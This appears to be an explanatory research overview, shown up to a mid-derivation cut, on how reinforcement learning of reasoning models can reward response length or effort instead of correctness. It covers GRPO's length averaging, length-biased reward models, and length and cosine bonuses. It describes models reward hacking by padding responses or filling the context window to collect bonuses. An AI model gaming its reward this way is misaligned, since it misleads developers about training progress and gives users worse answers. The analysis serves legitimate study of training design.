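# Rewarding effort instead of results when training reasoning models

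## How reasoning models are trained, and what it means to reward effort

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A central part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The score usually depends on whether the attempt solved the task. In some training runs it has also depended on how much effort the attempt involved, measured by quantities such as the amount of reasoning text or the number of requests to outside programs. Some developers have rewarded effort in this way deliberately, and others unintentionally.

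Language models read and write text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to models bill by the token. A model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every token that could come next, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore lead to many different responses. A response is one complete attempt at a task, including the reasoning. The reasoning text before the answer is called the chain of thought, and each token in it takes computing time whether or not it improves the answer.

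### The training loop

Before reinforcement learning, a model has usually been pretrained to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, then trained to imitate curated example replies. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that both stages weight every token in the training text equally, regardless of its quality. Reinforcement learning instead uses text the model has written, and gives each token a positive or negative number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that token's probability.

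For chat assistants, the reward is based on human judgments. Raters compare replies, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. In mathematics and programming, the reward can be more reliable, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against a set of tests.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained models on questions with checkable answers. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason from such questions, with no worked examples to imitate. In each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A rule-based checker gave credit for a correct final answer and further credit for placing the reasoning between designated tags. The software then compared the 16 responses to each question with one another and adjusted the model. The run lasted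 10,400 steps.

The comparison yields the advantage, which is how much better or worse a response scored than the average attempt at the same question. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, write it in its simplest form. For n responses with rewards r₁ to rₙ:

advantage of response i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n

Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. (Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, also divides these values by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.) The update makes the tokens of the correct responses more likely and those of the wrong responses less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap on the size of the change keeps one lucky batch from changing the model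 too much.

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. A correct response may contain one decisive step and forty sentences of dithering, and the update makes all of it more likely. If dithering is just as common in wrong responses, the increases and decreases cancel over many responses, but training doesn't remove the dithering either. Some developers instead score individual reasoning steps, which Wang and colleagues class as a process reward, but this requires building a judge that can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

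Subtracting the average also means that if all the responses to a question score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) explains that with a right-or-wrong reward, this happens exactly when the responses are all correct or all wrong.

### How effort gets into the reward

An outcome reward depends only on whether the response solved the task. An effort reward rises with the resources the response used. These may be tokens, tool calls (requests to an outside program such as a search engine) or subagents (separate model sessions that a main agent starts and gives part of the work). A length penalty lowers the reward as the response gets longer. R1-Zero's training used an outcome reward plus credit for formatting.

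The most explicit way to reward effort is to add a bonus to the reward formula, such as a fraction of a point for every thousand tokens.

If the people or models that score responses tend to prefer longer ones, length earns reward even though no formula mentions it. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports a case from a model that answers questions about audio. The full reward included a length penalty and scores for the reasoning against a rubric, meaning a list of criteria. Without the penalty, responses grew without bound, and correctness did not rise to match. Under plain GRPO on the same task, responses shrank to almost nothing because terse answers were enough to earn the outcome reward. Whether an outcome reward lengthens reasoning therefore depends on whether reasoning helps with the task. When DeepSeek built the judge that scored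 R1, R1-Zero's successor, for helpfulness, it assembled 66,000 pairs of replies in which the preferred and rejected ones had comparable lengths overall, so that the judge could not simply learn to favour the longer reply.

Training can reward effort even after responses have been scored, through the way the update is calculated. GRPO as first published divides each response's contribution by its length, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalises a long wrong answer less than a short wrong one.

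Rewarding effort allows reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not want. DeepSeek chose not to use neural networks to judge R1-Zero's reasoning because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large training runs. A model can exploit an effort reward even if the judge has no flaws, through padding, which is text or actions that use resources without helping to solve the task. Padding is far easier for a language model to produce than a correct proof.

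### Why a designer might pay for effort anyway

When a task is so hard that a model almost never solves it, an outcome reward gives the model almost nothing to learn from. Qu and colleagues gave a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) 32 attempts at each problem in a maths collection, and every attempt failed on more than half the problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from software projects. By step 146, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and the average reward was 0.18, slightly lower than at step 16. Training was stable, but the model had learned to fix no new bugs. Learning was also harder because the training set held only about 280 bugs and the final reward did not show which of the ten or so commands in an attempt had mattered.

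Newer models have the same trouble on longer tasks. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with GRPO on software repair and on research questions that require many searches. Accuracy rose by only 3.7 to 5.2 percentage points. After GRPO training, the model could solve 8.1% of a fixed set of repair tasks that the starting model had failed.

Rewarding effort seems to provide a training signal even when every attempt at a problem fails. The attempts all score zero for correctness but differ in length, so rewarding length makes their advantages nonzero, and a model that keeps going longer may find a solution. *Not All Tokens Matter* (Liu, Cao et al., 2025) makes this argument and proposes rewarding length early in training, while accuracy is still rising, and penalizing it once accuracy levels off.

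Such a reward ranks failed attempts by length, when it would be more useful to rank them by how close they came to succeeding. Some evidence on exploration bonuses comes from Qu and colleagues, though they didn't test a bonus for length. They rewarded the model for entropy, that is, for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. The hard problems became no more solvable, and the model's word choice grew steadily more random until training broke down. Two methods that don't reward effort did help. Qu and colleagues showed the model the opening of a human-written solution, so that it sometimes succeeded and the outcome reward had something to reinforce. Hou and colleagues had a stronger model write a short stretch in the middle of a failed attempt and let the weaker model finish, which raised the 8.1% to 18.9%.

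A designer may also reward effort because nobody can check the outcome. No program can mark an essay right or wrong, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists writing among the tasks for which a dependable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek fell back on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Length is easier to reward, since a program can measure it. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) used it even in mathematics, for problems without an answer key. A response earned credit for correct formatting and, if the format was right, further credit for length. The length credit rose up to a turning point and then fell, because length was only a stand-in for what the designers cared about, and very long responses may contain redundant or wrong derivations.

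Longer reasoning has also accompanied better results. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer throughout. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped.

The growth in R1-Zero's responses is weak evidence for rewarding length, because its reward contained no term for length. The responses grew at least partly because longer ones were more often correct, whereas a length bonus would reward longer responses whether or not they were correct. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes some of the growth to GRPO's division by length, which would weaken the case further. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) surveyed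 later experiments and found that accuracy typically climbs with length, peaks, and then declines. Wrong answers often came with longer reasoning than right ones. Reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, and sometimes makes it worse, is usually called overthinking. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) concludes that a raw count of tokens is an unreliable measure of useful effort.

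### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Let L be the length of a response in thousands of tokens, with a limit of 10, and let the probability of a correct answer be

p(L) = 0.8 − 0.3((L − 4)/4)²

A model that answers immediately is right half the time. Its accuracy rises to 80% at 4,000 tokens of reasoning and falls back to 50% by 8,000. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and nothing else affects the reward, the average reward equals p(L), the accuracy at reasoning length L, so the best length is 4,000 tokens.

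Suppose the model also receives a bonus of L/16, whether or not its answer is correct. Going from 4,000 to 5,000 tokens lowers accuracy by about 1.9 percentage points, which reduces the reward by 0.019, but the bonus adds 0.0625, so the total rises. Going from 5,000 to 6,000 tokens loses 0.056 through lower accuracy, so the total still rises slightly. Going from 6,000 to 7,000 loses 0.094, which is more than the bonus adds, so the total falls. Beyond the peak, accuracy falls at a rate of 0.0375(L − 4) per thousand tokens. The total reward is highest where this rate equals 0.0625, which gives L = 5.67 and an accuracy of about 74.8%.

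The average reward has meanwhile risen from 1.05 at the old length to 1.10 at the new one, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

| Reward | Best length (tokens) | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if correct | 4,000 | 80% |
| 1 if correct, plus L/16 | about 5,670 | 74.8% |
| 1 if correct, minus L/16 | about 2,330 | 74.8% |
| 1 if correct, plus L/8 | about 7,330 | 59.2% |
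| 1 + L/16 if correct, otherwise 0 | about 4,990 | 78.2% |

A penalty of L/16 lowers accuracy as much as the bonus does, because the curve is symmetrical, though the model then writes less than half as much. Doubling the bonus doubles the distance from the peak and quadruples the loss of accuracy. A bonus a tenth of the size would lower accuracy by only a twentieth of a percentage point, so a very small effort reward can be nearly harmless on a question like this one. Giving the bonus only for correct answers removes most of the loss.

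In general, a model that gets a bonus for each token stops where one more token would lower accuracy by as much as the bonus. If each token carries a charge instead, the model stops where one more token would raise accuracy by only as much as the charge. Accuracy here is in the same units as the reward for a correct answer.

The limit of 10,000 tokens keeps padding from earning more than the best honest attempt. Suppose the limit were instead 32,768, as it initially was for R1-Zero, and that accuracy dropped to zero a little past 10,000 tokens and stayed there. A response made entirely of padding earns L/16, so past about 17,600 tokens it would earn more than the best honest attempt. At the limit it would earn 2.05, almost twice as much and the most the formula can give, for an answer that is always wrong. Training might never reach that point, since it moves in small steps and would first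 have to cross a stretch of lower rewards.

Liu, Cao and colleagues derive the rule for a length penalty in their argument for rewarding length first and penalizing it later. They assume that accuracy rises with length up to some point and then stays flat, and they expect the early bonus to bring the model to that point. By the same rule, though, the bonus would keep increasing length past that point, because extra tokens never reduce accuracy. Length would stop growing only when the schedule turned the bonus into a penalty. However, the reward they used in training caps the bonus.

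Real curves are messier than either assumption. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models, changing only the method and strength of length control. One model, Qwen3-4B-Base, scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% with no length penalty, at over 12,000 tokens. Most of the curves similarly peaked and then fell, but the penalty-free version of another model did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better. They also found that when each model answered the same problem many times, its most common answer kept improving with length even where the average response got worse. The best length is therefore higher for someone who takes a vote over many responses than for someone who reads only one.

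How accuracy varies with response length also depends on the difficulty of the question. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) sorted questions by difficulty for models that had received no length training. On easy questions, accuracy was high at nearly every length. On questions the model could sometimes solve, it peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct responses. On the hardest questions, it was low at every length. This last result fits poorly with the exploration argument, because extra reasoning was supposed to help the model find a first success on those questions.

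If 1,000 tokens and 5,000 tokens give the same accuracy on an easy question, a pure outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages padding. But a habit of long reasoning that earns more reward on harder questions can carry over to easy ones. That would fit the observation in *HAPO* (2025) that models trained with only a correctness reward tend to write verbose responses even to simple questions. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise reports overthinking on simpler questions.

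When two responses are both correct, a reward for correctness alone treats them equally, but an effort reward favors the longer one. Suppose two correct responses to an easy question are 2,000 and 6,000 tokens long, and the bonus is L/16, with L in thousands of tokens. Their rewards are 1.125 and 1.375, and their advantages are −0.125 and +0.125, so the model can learn only to write more from this pair. GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation, which makes them −1 and +1, and they would be the same if the bonus were a hundredth of the size.

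## Longer answers rewarded by accident: preference judges and an averaging rule

The reward formula in the worked example included an explicit length bonus. Developers have also rewarded length without adding such a bonus, through the reward models that score chat assistants and through GRPO's division by response length.

### Reward models that preferred long replies

Replies usually get longer when developers train a chat assistant on human preferences, and for years most researchers attributed this to a quirk of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length alone. They took 7-billion-parameter models that had already learned to imitate example replies, trained a reward model for each of three settings, and then ran reinforcement learning with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, the usual algorithm before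 GRPO).

WebGPT contains general questions that need long answers, and human raters chose between pairs of answers. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange and treats the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote both replies and was instructed to make one worse.

Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other effects by sorting replies into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards before and after training within each bin. Any gain inside a bin must come from something other than length. The rest of the total gain comes from replies moving into longer bins, which already scored higher before training.

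| Setting | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the learned reward | Win rate with a length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Length accounted for less of the gain on Stack, where replies were already close to the length limit before training, so lengthening them could add little reward.

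The last column comes from an experiment in which Singhal and colleagues threw the reward model away and scored each reply by its length alone:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target and falls off evenly on both sides. It depends only on length, yet models trained with it beat the starting models about as often as models trained on learned preferences did.

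OpenAI models judged these comparisons in place of humans, and they may favour long replies. To check this, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight replies from the starting model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT, those replies averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while the length-trained model's replies averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length had therefore also changed the replies in other ways. One possible reason is that the training also penalised the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour. Without that penalty, the win rates dropped to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty ruled out repetitive text, so the model lengthened its replies with descriptive detail instead.

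The preference data favored longer replies only slightly. The longer reply was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models gave the two replies similar scores in most training pairs. When the scores differed widely, the preferred reply was usually the longer one, but when the models scored the wrong reply much higher, the preferred reply was usually the shorter one.

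Discarding pairs until longer and shorter replies won equally often gave mixed results. On Stack, the model trained this way wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and beat the normally trained model 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Matching lengths, as DeepSeek did when it built R1's helpfulness judge, is therefore a sensible precaution but may not always be enough.

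Changes to the reinforcement learning stage, including a length penalty, did no better. Replies were shorter than under normal training but still longer than at the start, the reward was lower, and in some runs the model failed to learn at all.

### Separating length from quality

*ODIN* (2024) changes the reward model instead, giving it one output for quality and another for length. Training requires the sum of the two to predict which reply the raters preferred. It also minimises

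|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

This expression reaches its lowest value, −1, when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A further term pushes the two outputs to use different features of the text. The length output can then capture the part of the preferences that length explains, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality output.

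On a set of human-ranked conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the longer reply had won in 66% of the test pairs. Eight students who compared replies of similar length preferred models trained with ODIN to models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. But ODIN did not fully separate quality from length. On pairs where the shorter reply had won, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

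In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) later applied ODIN to the WebGPT data, and accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.9%. They divided the pairs by the relative lengths of the winning and losing replies. ODIN raised the error rate from 19% to 45% on pairs where they judged length to be part of what raters wanted, and cut it from 64% to 39% on the rest.

Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants more text than someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. So Bu and colleagues kept the length score and added a third output, which depends only on the question and sets how much length counts. Accuracy rose to 63.2%. A chat model trained this way won 37% of comparisons against one trained on the ordinary reward model and lost 28%, with GPT-4o as judge. ODIN's model won 28%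 and lost 31%. Bu and colleagues also report that some combinations of model and data showed no length exploitation in preliminary experiments.

### R1-Zero's growing responses

None of this applies directly to R1-Zero, because a fixed program checked its answers and formatting. Its responses still grew longer throughout training, and many readers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason. The responses also began to include remarks such as "wait", followed by a correction, which became known as the "aha moment".

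In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues questioned both signs. They gave 500 competition maths questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, and found that it wrote such remarks before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses containing them were not reliably more accurate. They also argued that part of the growth in length could come from the GRPO formula itself.

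GRPO adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters, and J(θ) for the objective, the number that training tries to raise.
- E means an average over the training questions and the responses sampled for them.
- G is the number of responses to each question, and i runs from 1 to G.
- oᵢ is response i, |oᵢ| is its length in tokens, and t runs over its token positions.
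- ρᵢₜ is the probability that the model now gives to token t of response i, divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response.
- Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, including GRPO's division by the standard deviation.
- The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer of those limits, where ε is a small number. Because min takes the smaller of the two products, the objective stops rising once a token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction.

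The original algorithm also subtracts a weight β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from a reference model. Liu, Chen and colleagues leave this term out, as do many later training runs.

The length bias comes from the factor 1/|oᵢ|, which averages over the tokens of each response. Suppose half the responses to a question are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Each token carries −1/500 in a wrong answer of 500 tokens and −1/5,000 in a wrong answer of 5,000, so the update pushes down the long answer's tokens only a tenth as hard. Training therefore discourages the habits that produced the long wrong answer less than those that produced the short one. Among correct answers, the same rule favours short responses, because a token in a correct answer of 500 tokens carries +1/500, ten times as much as one in a correct answer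 of 5,000.

The standard derivation starts from the goal of raising the average reward and gives a plain sum over tokens, so the mathematics of the method provides no basis for dividing by the length of the response.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right", which divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length, rather than by each answer's own length. Every token of the two wrong answers then carries the same penalty. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answered correctly.

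One experiment compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using competition maths questions and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses lengthened under both algorithms as the reward rose. GRPO's responses kept growing when the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, length also rose with accuracy under GRPO, but it grew much less under Dr. GRPO.

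Five open-source codebases that implement PPO had the same flaw: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published formula does not divide by response length, but their code did. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where software packs text into blocks of equal size and averaging over a block is harmless. The finding also weakens some apparent confirmation of R1-Zero's result. SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero had used PPO and also saw responses grow longer during training, which seemed to rule out a peculiarity of GRPO as the cause, but their code contained the same bias.

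Length still rose with reward after the correction, so the flaw explains only part of the growth. *Cliff* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the rest. A response ends when the model writes a special end token, so its length depends on how likely that token is at each position. *Cliff* adds up the upward and downward pushes on all the tokens in a group, and finds that GRPO lengthens responses exactly when the correct ones are longer on average than the wrong ones. For example, if half the responses are correct, and they average 3,000 tokens while the wrong ones average 2,000, the upward pushes are larger in total and responses get longer.

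*Cliff* concludes from this that GRPO gives a model no way to earn reward by length alone, but the calculation works only if every token counts equally, as in Dr. GRPO. The original formula divides by response length, so each response's total weight is just its advantage, and the advantages in a group add up to zero whatever the lengths. *Cliff* therefore describes what remains after Dr. GRPO's correction better than it answers the criticism of the original formula.

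Nobody has published a rerun of R1-Zero with the corrected formula, and the models in these comparisons are hundreds of times smaller. We therefore don't know how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answer length came from the division.

### Do wrong answers drive the growth?

If the division is responsible, the extra length should come mainly from training on wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. When they trained it on both right and wrong answers, its wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially, while its right answers lengthened only slightly. When they trained it on right answers alone, there was no such growth.

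The comparison shows that wrong answers matter, but it does not show that the division is the reason, because the comparison changed which responses the model learned from and kept the formula's weighting the same. Discarding wrong answers also reduced the number of puzzles solved. The model trained only on right answers solved 53.6% of them, while the model trained on both solved 65.9%.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, found further signs of this pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on right answers and on wrong ones, then tested both versions on AIME 2024. The version trained on wrong answers scored higher, 54.9% against 49.2%. But when they capped responses at 8,192 tokens, its score fell by 3.9 percentage points and the other version's by 1.3, which suggests that the version trained on wrong answers relied more on long responses.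 Before this training, the model lost 16 points under the same cap, so even training on wrong answers alone made it less dependent on length. The training used the same token limit, which probably helped.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, agree that failure lengthens responses but dispute the explanation. They point out that a longer response adds terms to the sum in the GRPO formula as well as increasing the divisor, so the division doesn't simply shrink the total. In their account, when a response has a negative advantage, the update makes the end token less likely where the response stopped, so the model tends to keep writing. A positive advantage makes stopping there more likely.

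Their objection is correct about the total, but the argument for Dr. GRPO concerns the weight on each token, which does shrink as an answer gets longer. The two explanations are compatible. Training lowers the probability of the end token in a wrong answer with or without dividing by length, which could explain some of the growth in length that remained under Dr. GRPO. With the division, this push is ten times stronger in a wrong answer of 500 tokens than in one of 5,000, so the update discourages stopping early more than stopping late.

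Fatemi and colleagues also ran PPO on four olympiad problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model always failed. Every response earned −0.5, whatever its length, and responses grew anyway. This is good evidence that responses can lengthen without any benefit from longer reasoning. They derived an approximate formula for the loss, the quantity that PPO tries to lower:

average loss ≈ −R/(T(1 − λ))

R is the reward minus a second network's prediction of it, T is the response length, and λ is a setting, usually 0.95, that controls how strongly the final reward affects earlier tokens. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.02 at 500 tokens and 0.002 at 5,000. In their run, the loss also fell as responses grew, and they took this as proof that minimising the loss had caused the growth. But with a constant reward, the formula gives longer responses a smaller loss no matter why they are longer, so the correlation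 is weak evidence of that. The formula includes T because the loss is averaged over the response, the same practice that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in the five codebases.

By contrast, training with GRPO on four unsolvable problems shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, so only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. Responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur less of that penalty. Under GRPO, any push towards longer wrong answers therefore has to come from questions that the model sometimes gets right.

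Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model on three sets of questions of that kind, AIME problems that it initially solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time. Responses became shorter and more accurate in every set, under both PPO and GRPO. In a separate run, PPO training on eight maths problems cut the model's average response on AIME 2024 from 12,104 tokens to 6,752, while accuracy fell from 32.5% to 30.0%. These results don't rule out a length bias in R1-Zero's training, because Fatemi and colleagues started with a very different model. It had learned long reasoning from R1's responses, and its wrong answers were already about twice as long as its right ones, whereas R1-Zero began as a base model with much shorter responses.

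Most direct measurements have found a small bias. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model before and after 100 steps of GRPO on grade-school maths. Its wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, and its right answers stayed at 212. The test used only 100 questions and covered an early stage of training, before the growth that Liu, Chen and colleagues objected to. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) describes a variant that penalises long failures more heavily. The variant shortened wrong answers from 748 to 739 tokens in one comparison and from 781 to 759 in another.

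Nohara and colleagues saw a larger effect. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's averaging rule, its wrong answers became much longer than its right ones. The same thing happened under another method, DRPO. They also tested DAPO, a variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight per unit of advantage.

### GSPO, where the same rule can shorten responses

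In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the bias's effects in GRPO and GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), a related algorithm that developers adopted because it is more stable for some large models. They judged the effect in GRPO "not very significant" because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. The effect was stronger in GSPO, where it could make responses shorter.

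GSPO replaces GRPO's separate ratio for each token with a single ratio for the whole response:

s = (probability of the response now / probability when written)^(1/length)

GSPO's ratio s is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it keeps the averaging over length. GRPO excludes a single token when that token's ratio goes out of range, but GSPO can exclude the entire response when s does. Developers often set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one, so the clip removes more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among these the averaging rule favours shorter ones.

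*ReSPO* (2026) describes another dependence on length, caused by the exponent. Suppose each token in two responses, one of 500 tokens and one of 5,000, has become about 0.2% more likely. Then s is about 1.002 for both, but the total probability has risen by a factor of about 2.7 for the short response and about 22,000 for the long one. GSPO still gives them the same weight and clips them at the same point.

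Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, changing only the algorithm between runs. Its responses grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO. When they added maths problems that required more complex reasoning to the training data, responses grew longer under GSPO too.

Their correction multiplies each response's term in the objective by its length, which cancels the averaging. Compared with GSPO, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Base's average length on held-out questions from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens and its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.8% to 14.7%. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, average length rose from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy from 76.7% to 83.6%. Dr. GRPO had removed the same kind of averaging, but it made wrong answers shorter. Averaging shortens right answers and reduces the penalty on long wrong ones, so the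 effect of removing it depends on which of these two effects dominated the updates.

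## Bonuses for longer reasoning, and how models collected them

The models that wrote more after Liu, Yin and colleagues corrected GSPO also scored higher, which is a possible reason to reward length directly. Several groups had already tried this in 2025. In some of their runs, models ran out of room before giving an answer or filled the space by repeating themselves, while in others accuracy improved.

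### A bonus for every token

In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, the third report of the STILL project, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) noted that reasoning models write more when they are wrong. One 32-billion-parameter model averaged 8,059 tokens on the AIME 2024 questions it got right and 14,696 on those it got wrong. Because correct answers tend to be shorter and receive more reward, they feared that training would teach a model to write less and therefore search less widely for a solution. They tried five ways to prevent this on a model that had already learned long reasoning from examples.

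Three of the five change which responses the model learns from. Question selection keeps only questions whose correct responses are longer, on average, than the wrong ones. Response selection uses just the longest correct response and the shortest wrong one, provided the correct one is longer. A third method drops responses that hit the length limit, instead of treating them as wrong. The other two methods change the reward:

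length reward = L/L_max + c

word reward = min(A, 20)/20 + c

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. L is the length of the response, and L_max is the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one session. A is the number of times the response contains "however", "but", "wait", "verify" or "alternatively", which Chen and colleagues took as signs of careful reasoning.

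Under the length reward, a correct answer earns between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so every correct answer earns more than every wrong one, but models can still gain by padding. Getting the answer right adds 2 to the reward and filling the window adds 1, so using another tenth of the window raises the average reward as long as it lowers accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. The incentive is worse on hard questions. If a real attempt fills half the window and succeeds one time in five, it earns −0.1 on average, while a response that rambles until the software cuts it off earns 0, if the software counts it as wrong.

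All five methods lengthened responses, the length reward most and dropping the cut-off responses least. Every method except the word reward hurt accuracy. Chen and colleagues read through samples and found that fewer responses were finishing before the limit, and a response that never reaches an answer can't be correct. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues) reproduced the length reward and found the same problem. By step 54, 52.9% of responses hit the limit, and accuracy had dropped sharply.

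The calculation in *Cliff* predicts the lengthening under question selection, because for every remaining question the correct responses are longer on average than the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues attribute the exception to the word reward encouraging reasoning steps rather than length as such. The cap on that reward may be a simpler explanation. A model can collect the whole bonus with twenty words and gains nothing from more, so most of the window stays free for solving the problem. An uncapped word reward, or a length reward capped well below the window, would have helped separate the two explanations, but neither was among the five methods.

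They concluded that response length "is a consequence, not a cause, of performance improvement". The bonus experiments only partly support this, because they show that unfinished responses score badly, which would be true even if longer reasoning helped. Two other runs in the same report, with no length reward, are better evidence. A 32-billion-parameter base model went from 2.1% to 37.1% on AIME 2024 while its responses, initially about 500 tokens, grew longer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long reasoning went from 28.7% to 39.3% while its responses got slightly shorter. So accuracy can rise substantially without longer responses, at least in a model that already writes a lot.

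### The cosine reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) taught two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, to imitate long reasoning from a third model. They then ran PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for length. Both models wrote longer and longer responses until they reached the limit of their context window, about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. The researchers wanted a reward that would control length while still giving the model a reason to think longer about problems it couldn't solve.

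Their cosine reward pays more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Among correct answers, shorter ones earn more. Among wrong answers, shorter ones lose more. The formula is:

reward = r_L + ½(r₀ − r_L)(1 + cos(πL/L_max))

r₀ is the reward at length zero and r_L is the reward at the limit, with separate values for correct and wrong answers. In the main experiments, a correct answer earned 2 at length zero, falling to 1 at the limit, and a wrong answer earned −10, rising to 0. A response that reached the limit of 14,336 tokens earned −10 whatever it contained.

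| Length (tokens) | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 2.00 | −10.00 |
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| just under 14,336 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 14,336 | −10.00 | −10.00 |

A short correct answer earns the most, so the scheme looks as if it favours brevity. For most questions it does the reverse. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, however much it writes. Let k stand for ½(1 + cos(πL/L_max)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the response gets longer. The average reward below the limit is then:

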